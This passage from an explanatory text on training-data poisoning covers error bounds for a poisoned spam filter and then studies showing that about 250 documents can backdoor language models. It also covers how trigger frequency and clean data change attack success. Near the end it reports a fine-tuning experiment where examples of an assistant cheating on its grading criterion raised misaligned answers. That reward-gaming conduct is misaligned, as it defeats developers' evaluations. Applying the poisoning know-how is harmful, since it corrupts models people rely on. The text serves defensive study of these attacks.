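- λ compares the labels. It is the lowest total of err_P′ and err_U that a single rule in the class can achieve.

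To prove the bound, let h° be the rule that achieves λ. Whenever h is wrong on an email from U, either h° is wrong too or the two rules disagree, so err_U(h) is at most err_U(h°) plus their rate of disagreement under U. That rate is at most D higher than their rate of disagreement under P′, which is at most err_P′(h) + err_P′(h°). Adding the terms gives the bound.

Estimating D requires only unlabelled emails from both distributions, whereas estimating λ requires labels from U. *KL Guided Domain Adaptation* (2021) interprets λ as the mismatch in labelling, which is zero if both distributions follow the same labelling rule and the class contains that rule. *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) warns against ignoring λ, because if no rule does well on both distributions, we cannot adapt by reducing the training error.

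The two earlier "invoice" attacks, which both made the filter block messages with that word, show the difference. The learner has two rules, one that passes these messages and one that blocks them, and the rules agree on all other messages.

| | 50 messages added | 16 messages relabelled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of training mail with "invoice" (5% in use) | 9.5% | 5% |
| Training error of the blocking rule | 3.8% | 2.4% |
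| D | 4.5% | 0 |
| λ | 6.7% | 3.6% |
| Bound on the error in use | 15.0% | 6.0% |
| Actual error in use | 4% | 4% |

Comparing the training data with unlabelled mail from use would expose the added messages, because "invoice" is nearly twice as common in the training data as it should be. The comparison would not show whether an attacker or an honest change in people's mail was responsible. No amount of unlabelled mail helps against relabelling, because relabelling does not change the emails themselves. In the earlier lower-bound argument, trusted unlabelled mail exposed a hidden email only because that attack changed how often emails appeared.

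*Lecture 2* (Tian, 2024) gives a version of the bound that separates the two kinds of change. With unlimited data, the learner's error in use exceeds the best possible error by at most twice the average difference in labelling plus twice the total variation distance between the inputs. For the relabelled messages, the labelling term is 2 × 1.6% and the input term is 0. The best possible error is 1%, so the bound is 1% + 3.2% = 4.2%, close to the actual 4%. All of the increase comes from the difference in labelling, which cannot be measured from unlabelled mail.

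Many adaptation methods transform the inputs so that the training data and the data met in use look alike. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) explains that this can be insufficient when no single rule has a low error on both. These methods would have no difference to remove under the relabelling attack, because it changes only the labels and leaves the inputs as they were.

### Testing on clean data

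Examples held out from a poisoned collection come from P′, so testing on them measures err_P′(h). A larger test set only measures this wrong quantity more precisely. In the relabelling attack, the held-out error is 2.4% for blocking and 2.6% for passing, so the worse rule, blocking, scores better. Averaging results over several splits does not help, because every split contains the same share of poison.

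A separately sourced clean set can measure err_P(h), provided that the adversary could not influence it and someone reliable has checked its labels. With n clean emails that took no part in training, the measured error is within

√(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

of the true error with probability at least 1 − δ. Chen, Berrett and colleagues use the same expression to work out how much a sample of limited size can certify. At 95% confidence, 1,000 emails give a margin of 4.3 percentage points, which is larger than the damage from either "invoice" attack. A margin of 3 points takes about 2,050 emails, and a margin of 1 point takes about 18,400. Halving the smallest harm that the test can reliably detect requires four times as many clean emails.

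The damage from the attack that adds 50 messages is the difference in error between the blocking rule and the better rule that the learner rejected. The developer can see it only by testing both rules on clean mail. Comparing the error on the clean set with the error on held-out data from the collection would miss the attack, because the two errors are close, at 4% and 3.8%.

That comparison can also take much less clean data. The two rules differ only on messages with "invoice", so the rest of the mail adds no noise. Among 300 clean emails, about 15 would contain the word, and about 12 of those would be legitimate. The rule that passes these messages would score better about 99% of the time. However, the better rule must be among the developer's candidates, and comparing more candidates takes more clean emails.

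A clean set can also help the developer decide between the two treatments of the Portuguese email. If such mail makes up 10% of the total, a sample of 30 trusted emails has about a 96% chance of including at least one. If none appears, the developer has good reason to suspect the training example.

Testing on clean emails can still miss rare harms. If an attack blocks one company's invoices, which make up one email in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 clean emails for a 95% chance of including at least one of those invoices. A backdoor may not show up in a clean sample of any size, because clean emails need not contain its trigger.

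Because the clean set must come from elsewhere, it may differ from P even if it is free of poison. Suppose a company has its employees label their own mail to test a filter that serves the general public. A high error on that mail could mean that the training data are poisoned, or only that the employees receive a different kind of mail.

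## Share or number of poisoned examples in language models

A share of 1% means ten emails in a collection of a thousand, but it can mean more than a million documents in the training data of a large language model (LLM). In its main training phase, called pretraining, an LLM learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) using billions of tokens of text, most of them from the public web. If poisoning works only above some fixed share, models become harder to poison as their training data grow. But if a fixed number of documents is enough, they become easier to poison, because an attacker has more places to add the same amount of text.

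### About 250 documents at every size

Earlier studies of pretraining assumed an attacker who controls a share of the data, such as 0.1%. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, instead tested an attacker who controls a fixed number of documents. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common guideline for using a computing budget well. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set at random positions. They also trained the two smallest models on half and double that amount of text, and ran every combination with three random seeds, for a total of 72 models.

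The poison was meant to plant a backdoor that made the model produce gibberish after a short trigger string and write normally otherwise. Souly and colleagues measured success by comparing the perplexity of the model's text with and without the trigger. Perplexity measures how unpredictable a text is, so it is high for gibberish. They counted an increase of more than 50 as a successful attack. With 250 documents, the increase was above 200 at the end of training for every model size, but the attack failed with 100.

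The 250 documents contain about 420,000 tokens in total, which is a smaller share of the data for each larger model.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% |
| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% |

If the attack on the largest model had required 0.1% of the training data, the attacker would have needed about 155,000 documents of the same length.

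In this table, the larger models were also trained on more data. Larger models learn more from each example, which might have made up for the dilution of the poisoned examples. But the attack worked about equally well when models of a fixed size were trained on half or double the usual amount of clean text, which suggests that this isn't the whole explanation.

In further experiments, Souly and colleagues separated share from number more directly. They resumed the pretraining of Pythia, an open 6.9-billion-parameter model, and planted a backdoor that switches its output from English to German. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and the attack succeeded at about the same rate in runs trained on the same number of poisoned examples, whatever the share. The amount of earlier clean training also made little difference. A batch is the group of examples a model processes before each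 update of its parameters. Four batches made up entirely of poisoned examples were enough to plant the backdoor, whether the model had already trained on 35,000 clean batches or 142,000.

The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, a shorter phase in which developers train a finished model on examples of the behaviour they want. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct so that a trigger would make it comply with harmful requests. Increasing the data set from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples the attack needed. For the language switch in GPT-3.5 Turbo, the success rate passed 80% at between 50 and 90 poisoned examples for all data set sizes in that range. They fitted a formula to these runs in which the required number grows with the logarithm of the logarithm of the data set's size. By that formula, a hundredfold increase from 1,000 examples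 raises the required number by only about five, though they warn that small changes to the data can produce a different formula.

The number of poisoned examples an attack needs is "near-constant" only for a given training procedure. When Souly and colleagues multiplied the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, by 16, the number needed for 80% success fell from 90 to 20.

### What remains unknown

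The runs that trained models from scratch tested a backdoor that only makes the model produce gibberish. A user would notice this at once, and it is about the simplest change a poisoner could make to a model's output. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviour needs more poisoned documents.

They also did not establish whether a backdoor from pretraining survives realistic post-training, the later training that makes a model a helpful assistant and teaches it to refuse harmful requests. Their small tests suggest that it might not. After planting the language switch, they fine-tuned the models to answer German questions in English. Using 50 to 100 such examples sharply reduced the backdoor's success rate in GPT-3.5 Turbo, though not to zero, and using the full set of 2,000 brought it close to zero in Pythia. But these examples targeted the planted behaviour, and a developer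 who does not know what an attacker has planted may not have such examples. Further training on ordinary text also weakened the backdoor in Pythia, but slowly.

The largest model had 13 billion parameters, and only the two smallest were trained on more text than the guideline recommends. The results support a constant number of poisoned documents over a roughly twentyfold range of data, and applying that finding to much larger models is extrapolation. Souly and colleagues also put the documents straight into the training data. An attacker on the web would have to post many more than 250, because extraction and filtering remove most of them.

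### How a tiny share can control a rare trigger

A share of 0.00016% can matter because the trigger hardly occurs anywhere else. Let p be the natural frequency of the trigger, meaning the share of clean documents that contain it, and suppose that every poisoned document contains it. The "invoice" formula, for a word that never appears in clean spam, then gives the poisoned share among all documents that contain the trigger:

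η / (η + (1 − η)p).

With η = 0.0000016 and p equal to one in a billion, the result is above 99.9%.

If clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's training data held about 155 million documents. We would expect 0.15 documents to contain the trigger by chance, compared with 250 poisoned ones. The table shows how the result changes if the trigger is more common, or if the developer collects ten times as much clean data while the attacker adds nothing.

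| Natural frequency of the trigger | Clean documents with the trigger | Poisoned share of documents with the trigger | Poisoned share with ten times the clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 0.15 | 99.9% | 99.4% |
| 1 in a million | 155 | 62% | 14% |
| 1 in a thousand | 155,000 | 0.16% | 0.016% |

For the rarest trigger, the extra clean data makes almost no difference, so a fixed number of poisoned documents still determines how the model responds to it. For a string that occurs in one document in a thousand, the attacker would need about 155,000 poisoned documents to match the clean ones that contain it, and ten times as many if the collection grew tenfold. An attack on a common word therefore still requires poisoning a fixed share of the collection.

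The total variation distance between the clean and the poisoned distribution is at most η in every row. This limits the absolute change in an event's probability, but not the relative change. The probability that a document contains the trigger rises from one in a billion to about 1.6 in a million. That increase is tiny, but it makes the trigger about 1,600 times as likely to appear, and nearly all documents that contain it now train the model to produce the planted behaviour.

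This explanation is based on arithmetic and is not a finding of Souly and colleagues. It accounts for the small effect of extra clean data, but not for the threshold between 100 and 250 documents. With 100 poisoned documents, the poisoned share among documents with the rarest trigger would still be above 99.8%, yet the attack failed. The trigger also has to appear often enough in training for the model to learn what follows it, which the formula doesn't take into account.

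### The trigger also has to appear in use

A backdoored model behaves almost exactly like a clean one on ordinary text. Souly and colleagues tested a poisoned Pythia model on seven standard benchmarks, covering tasks such as science questions and reasoning, and its accuracy on each was within one percentage point of the clean model's.

Like the harm from the filter that blocks one company's invoices, the harm from the backdoor is too rare under P to show in average accuracy or to break the 2τ bound. If the trigger occurs in one input in a billion, the backdoor lowers the model's accuracy by at most one billionth.

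Serious harm requires the trigger to appear more often in use than it does under P. Suppose the attacker gets it into one input in a hundred, for example by placing it on web pages that people ask the model to summarise. If the backdoor always works, the model fails on about 1% of inputs, ten million times as many as before. The attacker has then moved both the training distribution, P′, and the distribution in use, U, away from P, the first by poisoning the data and the second by inserting the trigger. The harm depends on both changes, because the trigger has no effect on a clean model and the poisoned model does almost no damage without it.

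A test on clean data can therefore show how well the model will perform in use only if inputs in use resemble clean inputs. In the example, the total variation distance between U and P is about 0.01, and the average error rises by about that much. For one person whose documents all contain the trigger, the distance is close to 1, and the clean test gives no guarantee about the model's error on those documents.

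In some attacks, users supply the trigger themselves, so the attacker doesn't have to insert one. In *PoisonForge*, Sun, Suri and colleagues (2026) used a whole task as the trigger. They added 10 poisoned examples of a writing task, such as composing a poem from a title, to 1,000 clean examples of 20 other tasks. The poisoned answers included a chosen item, such as a country or a year, and the attack succeeded if the fine-tuned model also included it when given new titles. The success rate was above 70% for 11 of 12 models, each in its most vulnerable configuration. On poems of medium length, it averaged 38.8% across all models and configurations, and the chosen item appeared in only about 0.5% of answers to other tasks.

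The ten poisoned examples are about 1% of this training set, but they are its only examples of the target task. In the formula, p is zero for the clean fine-tuning data, although people may often ask for poems once the model is in use. If 50 of the clean examples had also been poems, only a sixth of the poems would have been poisoned. The poisoned share of the task's examples therefore describes the attack better than the overall share of 1%.

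### General damage and the poisoned share

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything cannot rely on a rare trigger. The poisoned examples have to counteract what the model learns about ordinary text from clean data, so we expect the attack's success to depend on their share of the training data.

Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this kind of damage. They pretrained models with 135 million to 1.3 billion parameters on web text, with a range of poisoned shares larger than those common in research on backdoors. The poisoned documents contained a trigger followed by random text or by a switch into French, but Halder and colleagues tested the models on ordinary text without the trigger. Let Δ be the relative increase in perplexity on that text compared with a clean model of the same size and training. They found that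 approximately

Δ ≈ C · η^a.

The constant C and the exponent a change with the size of the model and the length of training. The exponent determines how much removing poison reduces the damage. If filtering cuts η to a tenth, the damage falls to a hundredth for a = 2, to a tenth for a = 1 and to about a third for a = 0.5.

The measured exponents are generally not whole numbers, which is surprising because a simple argument gives a = 2. Take a model with one parameter w. Let its loss on clean data be w²/2, which is lowest at w = 0, and let its loss on poisoned data be (w − 1)²/2, which is lowest at w = 1. Training on the mixture minimises

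(1 − η) · w²/2 + η · (w − 1)²/2.

The minimum is at w = η, so the parameter moves in proportion to the poisoned share. The clean loss there is η²/2. The damage is quadratic because the clean loss is flat at its lowest point, so a small step away raises it very little. The extra loss is 0.00005 at η = 0.01 and 0.005 at η = 0.1.

Halder and colleagues proved that this holds generally for a small poisoned share under three conditions. The losses must be smooth enough near the clean optimum for a power series to describe them, the clean loss must curve upwards in every direction from that optimum, and the measure of damage must also be at its minimum there. The damage is then a sum of whole-number powers of η that normally starts with η². The theorem does not cover the earlier hinge-loss example, in which one poisoned email in a thousand reversed the filter, because the hinge loss has a kink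 at the correct weight.

More parameters or a more elaborate smooth loss cannot produce a fractional exponent, so at least one of the conditions must fail. Halder and colleagues propose a combination of heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples can be very large, and a cut-off that depends on the amount of poison. Suppose the learner estimates an average and the probability that a clean value exceeds u is u^(−2) for u above 1. To limit the influence of poison, the learner clips every value at some level M. This has two costs:

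- Clipping removes genuine information from the tail, which lowers the estimate by 1/M.
- Each poisoned value can still be as large as M, so poison can raise the estimate by about ηM.

Adding the two gives a cautious estimate of the error, which is smallest at M = 1/√η, where it equals 2√η. The damage in squared error is 4η. At η = 1%, the learner clips at 10 and the damage is 0.04. At η = 0.01%, it clips at 100 and the damage is 0.0004. A hundredth of the poison therefore does a hundredth of the damage, whereas under a quadratic law it would do a ten-thousandth. The quadratic law fails because the problem itself changes with η, as the learner can clip less when the poisoned share is smaller.

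More generally, if the tail falls as u^(−q), with q above 1, the exponent is 2 − 2/q. It is 4/3 for q = 3 and approaches 2 as q grows and large values become rarer.

That exponent applies when data is plentiful. For a model with many features, Halder and colleagues found an exponent of q/(q + 2) when the number of examples grows only in proportion to the number of features. For q = 2, this gives 0.5 instead of 1. With plentiful data, every feature receives many clean and poisoned examples, and the clean ones dilute the poison. Most features receive no poison when data is scarce, but one that does may have only a few clean examples to outweigh it, and its error is large. A rare trigger is similar, because there is almost no clean data about it.

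It is less certain that the law for these models also holds for language models. Halder and colleagues suggest that limited training time acts like clipping. A model learns some patterns very slowly, and stopping training early cuts off these patterns, through which poison can build up the most influence. They found numerical signs of the required heavy tail in a model with 168 million parameters, but they describe the link as a modelling hypothesis. They also expect that the law might change at very small poisoned shares, so it is not a sound basis for predicting general damage at 0.00016%.

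Lower rates can also weaken backdoors. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports success on 20.0% of test prompts at a poison rate of 0.1%, but on only 0.8% at 0.01% and 1.4% at 0.0005%. Each figure comes from a single training run, so the small rise at the lowest rate is probably chance. The training set stayed the same size, so the number of poisoned documents fell along with their share, and we cannot tell which weakened the attack. But the lowest rate still amounted to 2,500 documents, ten times as many as the gibberish backdoor needed, so the figure of 250 does not apply to every behaviour.

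### When clean data makes the poison work

Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found in *Homeopathic Learning* that clean data can strengthen an attack. In earlier results, it had either weakened the attack or made no difference.

In the main experiment, the researchers told the language model Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user called Michael. The lists contained no German. They then fine-tuned the original model on these lists and asked it ordinary questions. Cloud and colleagues had already shown that a model can pick up a trait from data that do not visibly contain it, provided the same model produced the data.

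After training on 5,000 of these lists alone, the model never answered in German. Clarke and colleagues then added 100,000 clean lists, which the model had written for other users without the instruction about German. This reduced the poisoned share from 100% to about 5%. A new model trained on the combined lists answered in German 72.0% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it mentioned another name or none.

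They also varied the share of poisoned examples in a training set of fixed size. With 30,000 examples, the rate of German answers was 0% when all the data were clean, peaked at 58.7% when 30% were poisoned, and fell to 0% when all were poisoned.

Longer training does not explain the rise. Clarke and colleagues trained the model on the 5,000 poisoned lists for as many steps as the largest mixture had received, and it still gave no German answers. With 20 times as many poisoned lists and no clean ones, the rate reached only 4.0%. The clean data also had to be number lists, since the rate was 0% when general instructions and answers replaced them.

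The trigger-frequency formula cannot explain these results, because no clean list contained the name Michael and the poisoned share among examples with the trigger was therefore 100% in every mixture. The mixtures differed in the evidence they provided about examples without the trigger. When every training example contains the name, the name does not help to predict anything, so training does not favor connecting it with the planted trait.

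### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to the data and penalizes large weights. One feature represents the task (continuing a list of numbers) and the other represents the trigger (the name Michael). The task feature is much larger because the name is only a small part of each example.

Suppose the task feature has size 10 and the trigger feature has size 1, and let an output of 1 stand for the planted trait. Every poisoned example contains both features, so the weights have to satisfy

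10 · w_task + 1 · w_trigger = 1.

Many pairs of weights do this. The penalty selects the smallest pair, which is w_task = 10/101 and w_trigger = 1/101. The task then accounts for nearly all of the trait. An ordinary question that mentions Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the output is 1/101, or about 1% of the trait.

Clean examples contain the task without the trait, which adds the requirement

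10 · w_task = 0.

The poisoned examples are unchanged, but the clean ones rule out the other explanation for them, so w_task must now be 0 and w_trigger must be 1. The same question about Michael therefore produces the full trait.

With n_p poisoned and n_c clean examples, the share of the trait that appears in ordinary questions with the trigger is

L = 1 / (1 + 1,500/n_p + 1,500/(50 + s · n_c)).

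Here s measures how closely the clean task resembles the poisoned one, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same task. Clarke and colleagues chose the constants 50 and 1,500 for illustration. With 5,000 poisoned examples, L is 3% without clean data and 76% with 100,000 clean examples from the same task. If the clean data is unrelated, s is 0 and L stays at 3% however much the developer adds. L is zero when there are no poisoned examples.

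For a mixture of fixed size, the formula also gives low values at the lowest and highest poisoned shares and higher values in between. However, for perfectly matching data it puts the peak at about 50% poisoned, while the experiment found it at 30%. It also cannot explain why Gemma-3-4b-it, another small model, learned the trait from 50,000 poisoned lists without any clean data. Clarke and colleagues present the formula as a simplified hypothesis.

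As n_c grows without limit, the last term disappears and L depends only on n_p. This matches the pattern Souly and colleagues observed. Pretraining data already contain more than enough documents without the trigger to provide contrast, so adding more clean data should change little. Adding clean examples matters most when an attacker has supplied nearly all the training data on a narrow task.

### The same effect in a digit classifier

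The effect can occur without language models or hidden signals in lists of numbers. Clarke and colleagues also trained a small image classifier on handwritten digits, then fine-tuned it on 500 poisoned images. Each showed a digit from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and was labelled 7. The training set also contained the digits 5, 6, 8 and 9, correctly labelled and without the patch.

They then added the patch to test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9, which had never been poisoned. The classifier labelled 9.8% of them as 7. After training with 9,000 additional clean images of the digits 0 to 4, it labelled 60.5% of the patched images as 7, but almost none of the test images without the patch. When the additional clean images were of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead, the rate fell to 6.2%.

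Without clean images of 0 to 4, the classifier can fit the poisoned images by labeling those digits as 7s and ignoring the patch. Clean images rule this out, so the classifier has to use the patch. The patch nearly always caused the digits 0 to 4 to be classified as 7s, with or without clean images, so adding clean images spread an existing backdoor to other digits.

Clarke and colleagues found a weaker version of the effect for harmful behaviour. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on examples in which an assistant cheats on the criterion used to judge its work, under an instruction that asks only for a passing grade. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions under that instruction were misaligned, meaning harmful or hostile to people's interests, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate was 15.7% when the examples made up 20% of the data and the rest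 was normal answers. A developer who tests a suspicious data set by training on it alone could therefore underestimate the harm it would do when mixed with other data.

All the language-model experiments fine-tuned small models, with no pretraining. Still, they show that harm doesn't always rise with the poisoned share, even when the attacker's examples stay the same. This is consistent with worst-case limits that rise with η, because an adversary who controls all 30,000 lists could make 70% of them honest and get the stronger effect.

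### Which unit fits which aim

The evidence supports different units for different aims.

| Aim of the attack | Most useful unit |
|---|---|
| Lower quality on ordinary text | Share of all training tokens |
| Plant a backdoor with a very rare trigger | Number of poisoned examples |
| Change behaviour on a common word or request | Poisoned share among examples that contain it |
| Plant a trait that the model could attribute to the task or to the trigger | Number of poisoned examples and number of matching clean ones |

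The case for limiting the number of poisoned examples, rather than their share, is strongest for simple backdoors with rare triggers. Even a limit of 0.01% would allow about 15,500 poisoned documents in the training data of the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, 62 times as many as the attack needed. A limit on number is less suitable for attacks that aim to cause general damage, because 15,500 bad documents could ruin a small collection but hardly affect a large one.

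The frequency of the trigger in clean data connects these two cases. If the trigger almost never appears there, the number of poisoned examples determines whether the model learns the association. As the trigger becomes more common, clean examples begin to contradict the poisoned ones, and the attacker has to add more poison as the dataset grows. A developer usually doesn't know the trigger and so can't calculate p for a real attack, but can assume the worst case, a trigger that never appears in the clean data.

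The number of poisoned examples per batch has some effect, but the evidence does not support a general threshold. In the Pythia experiments, batches that were half poison required more poisoned examples in total than batches with 10% poison. Souly and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate updates on poisoned data, so packing many examples into one update wastes some of them. Clarke and colleagues found that, at very low poisoned shares, adding clean lists weakened the effect again once a batch held fewer than one poisoned list on average. Yet the backdoor still worked in the largest pretraining run, where the 250 poisoned documents were about a billion tokens apart on average and nearly every batch had none.

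Counts of poisoned examples can be compared between studies only if each study also reports the examples' length, how many times training repeats them and the learning rate. Sun and colleagues trained on their 10 poisoned examples up to six times each, for a total of up to 60 exposures. Those examples were 1% of the training set by count but 1.8% by tokens, because they were longer than the clean ones.
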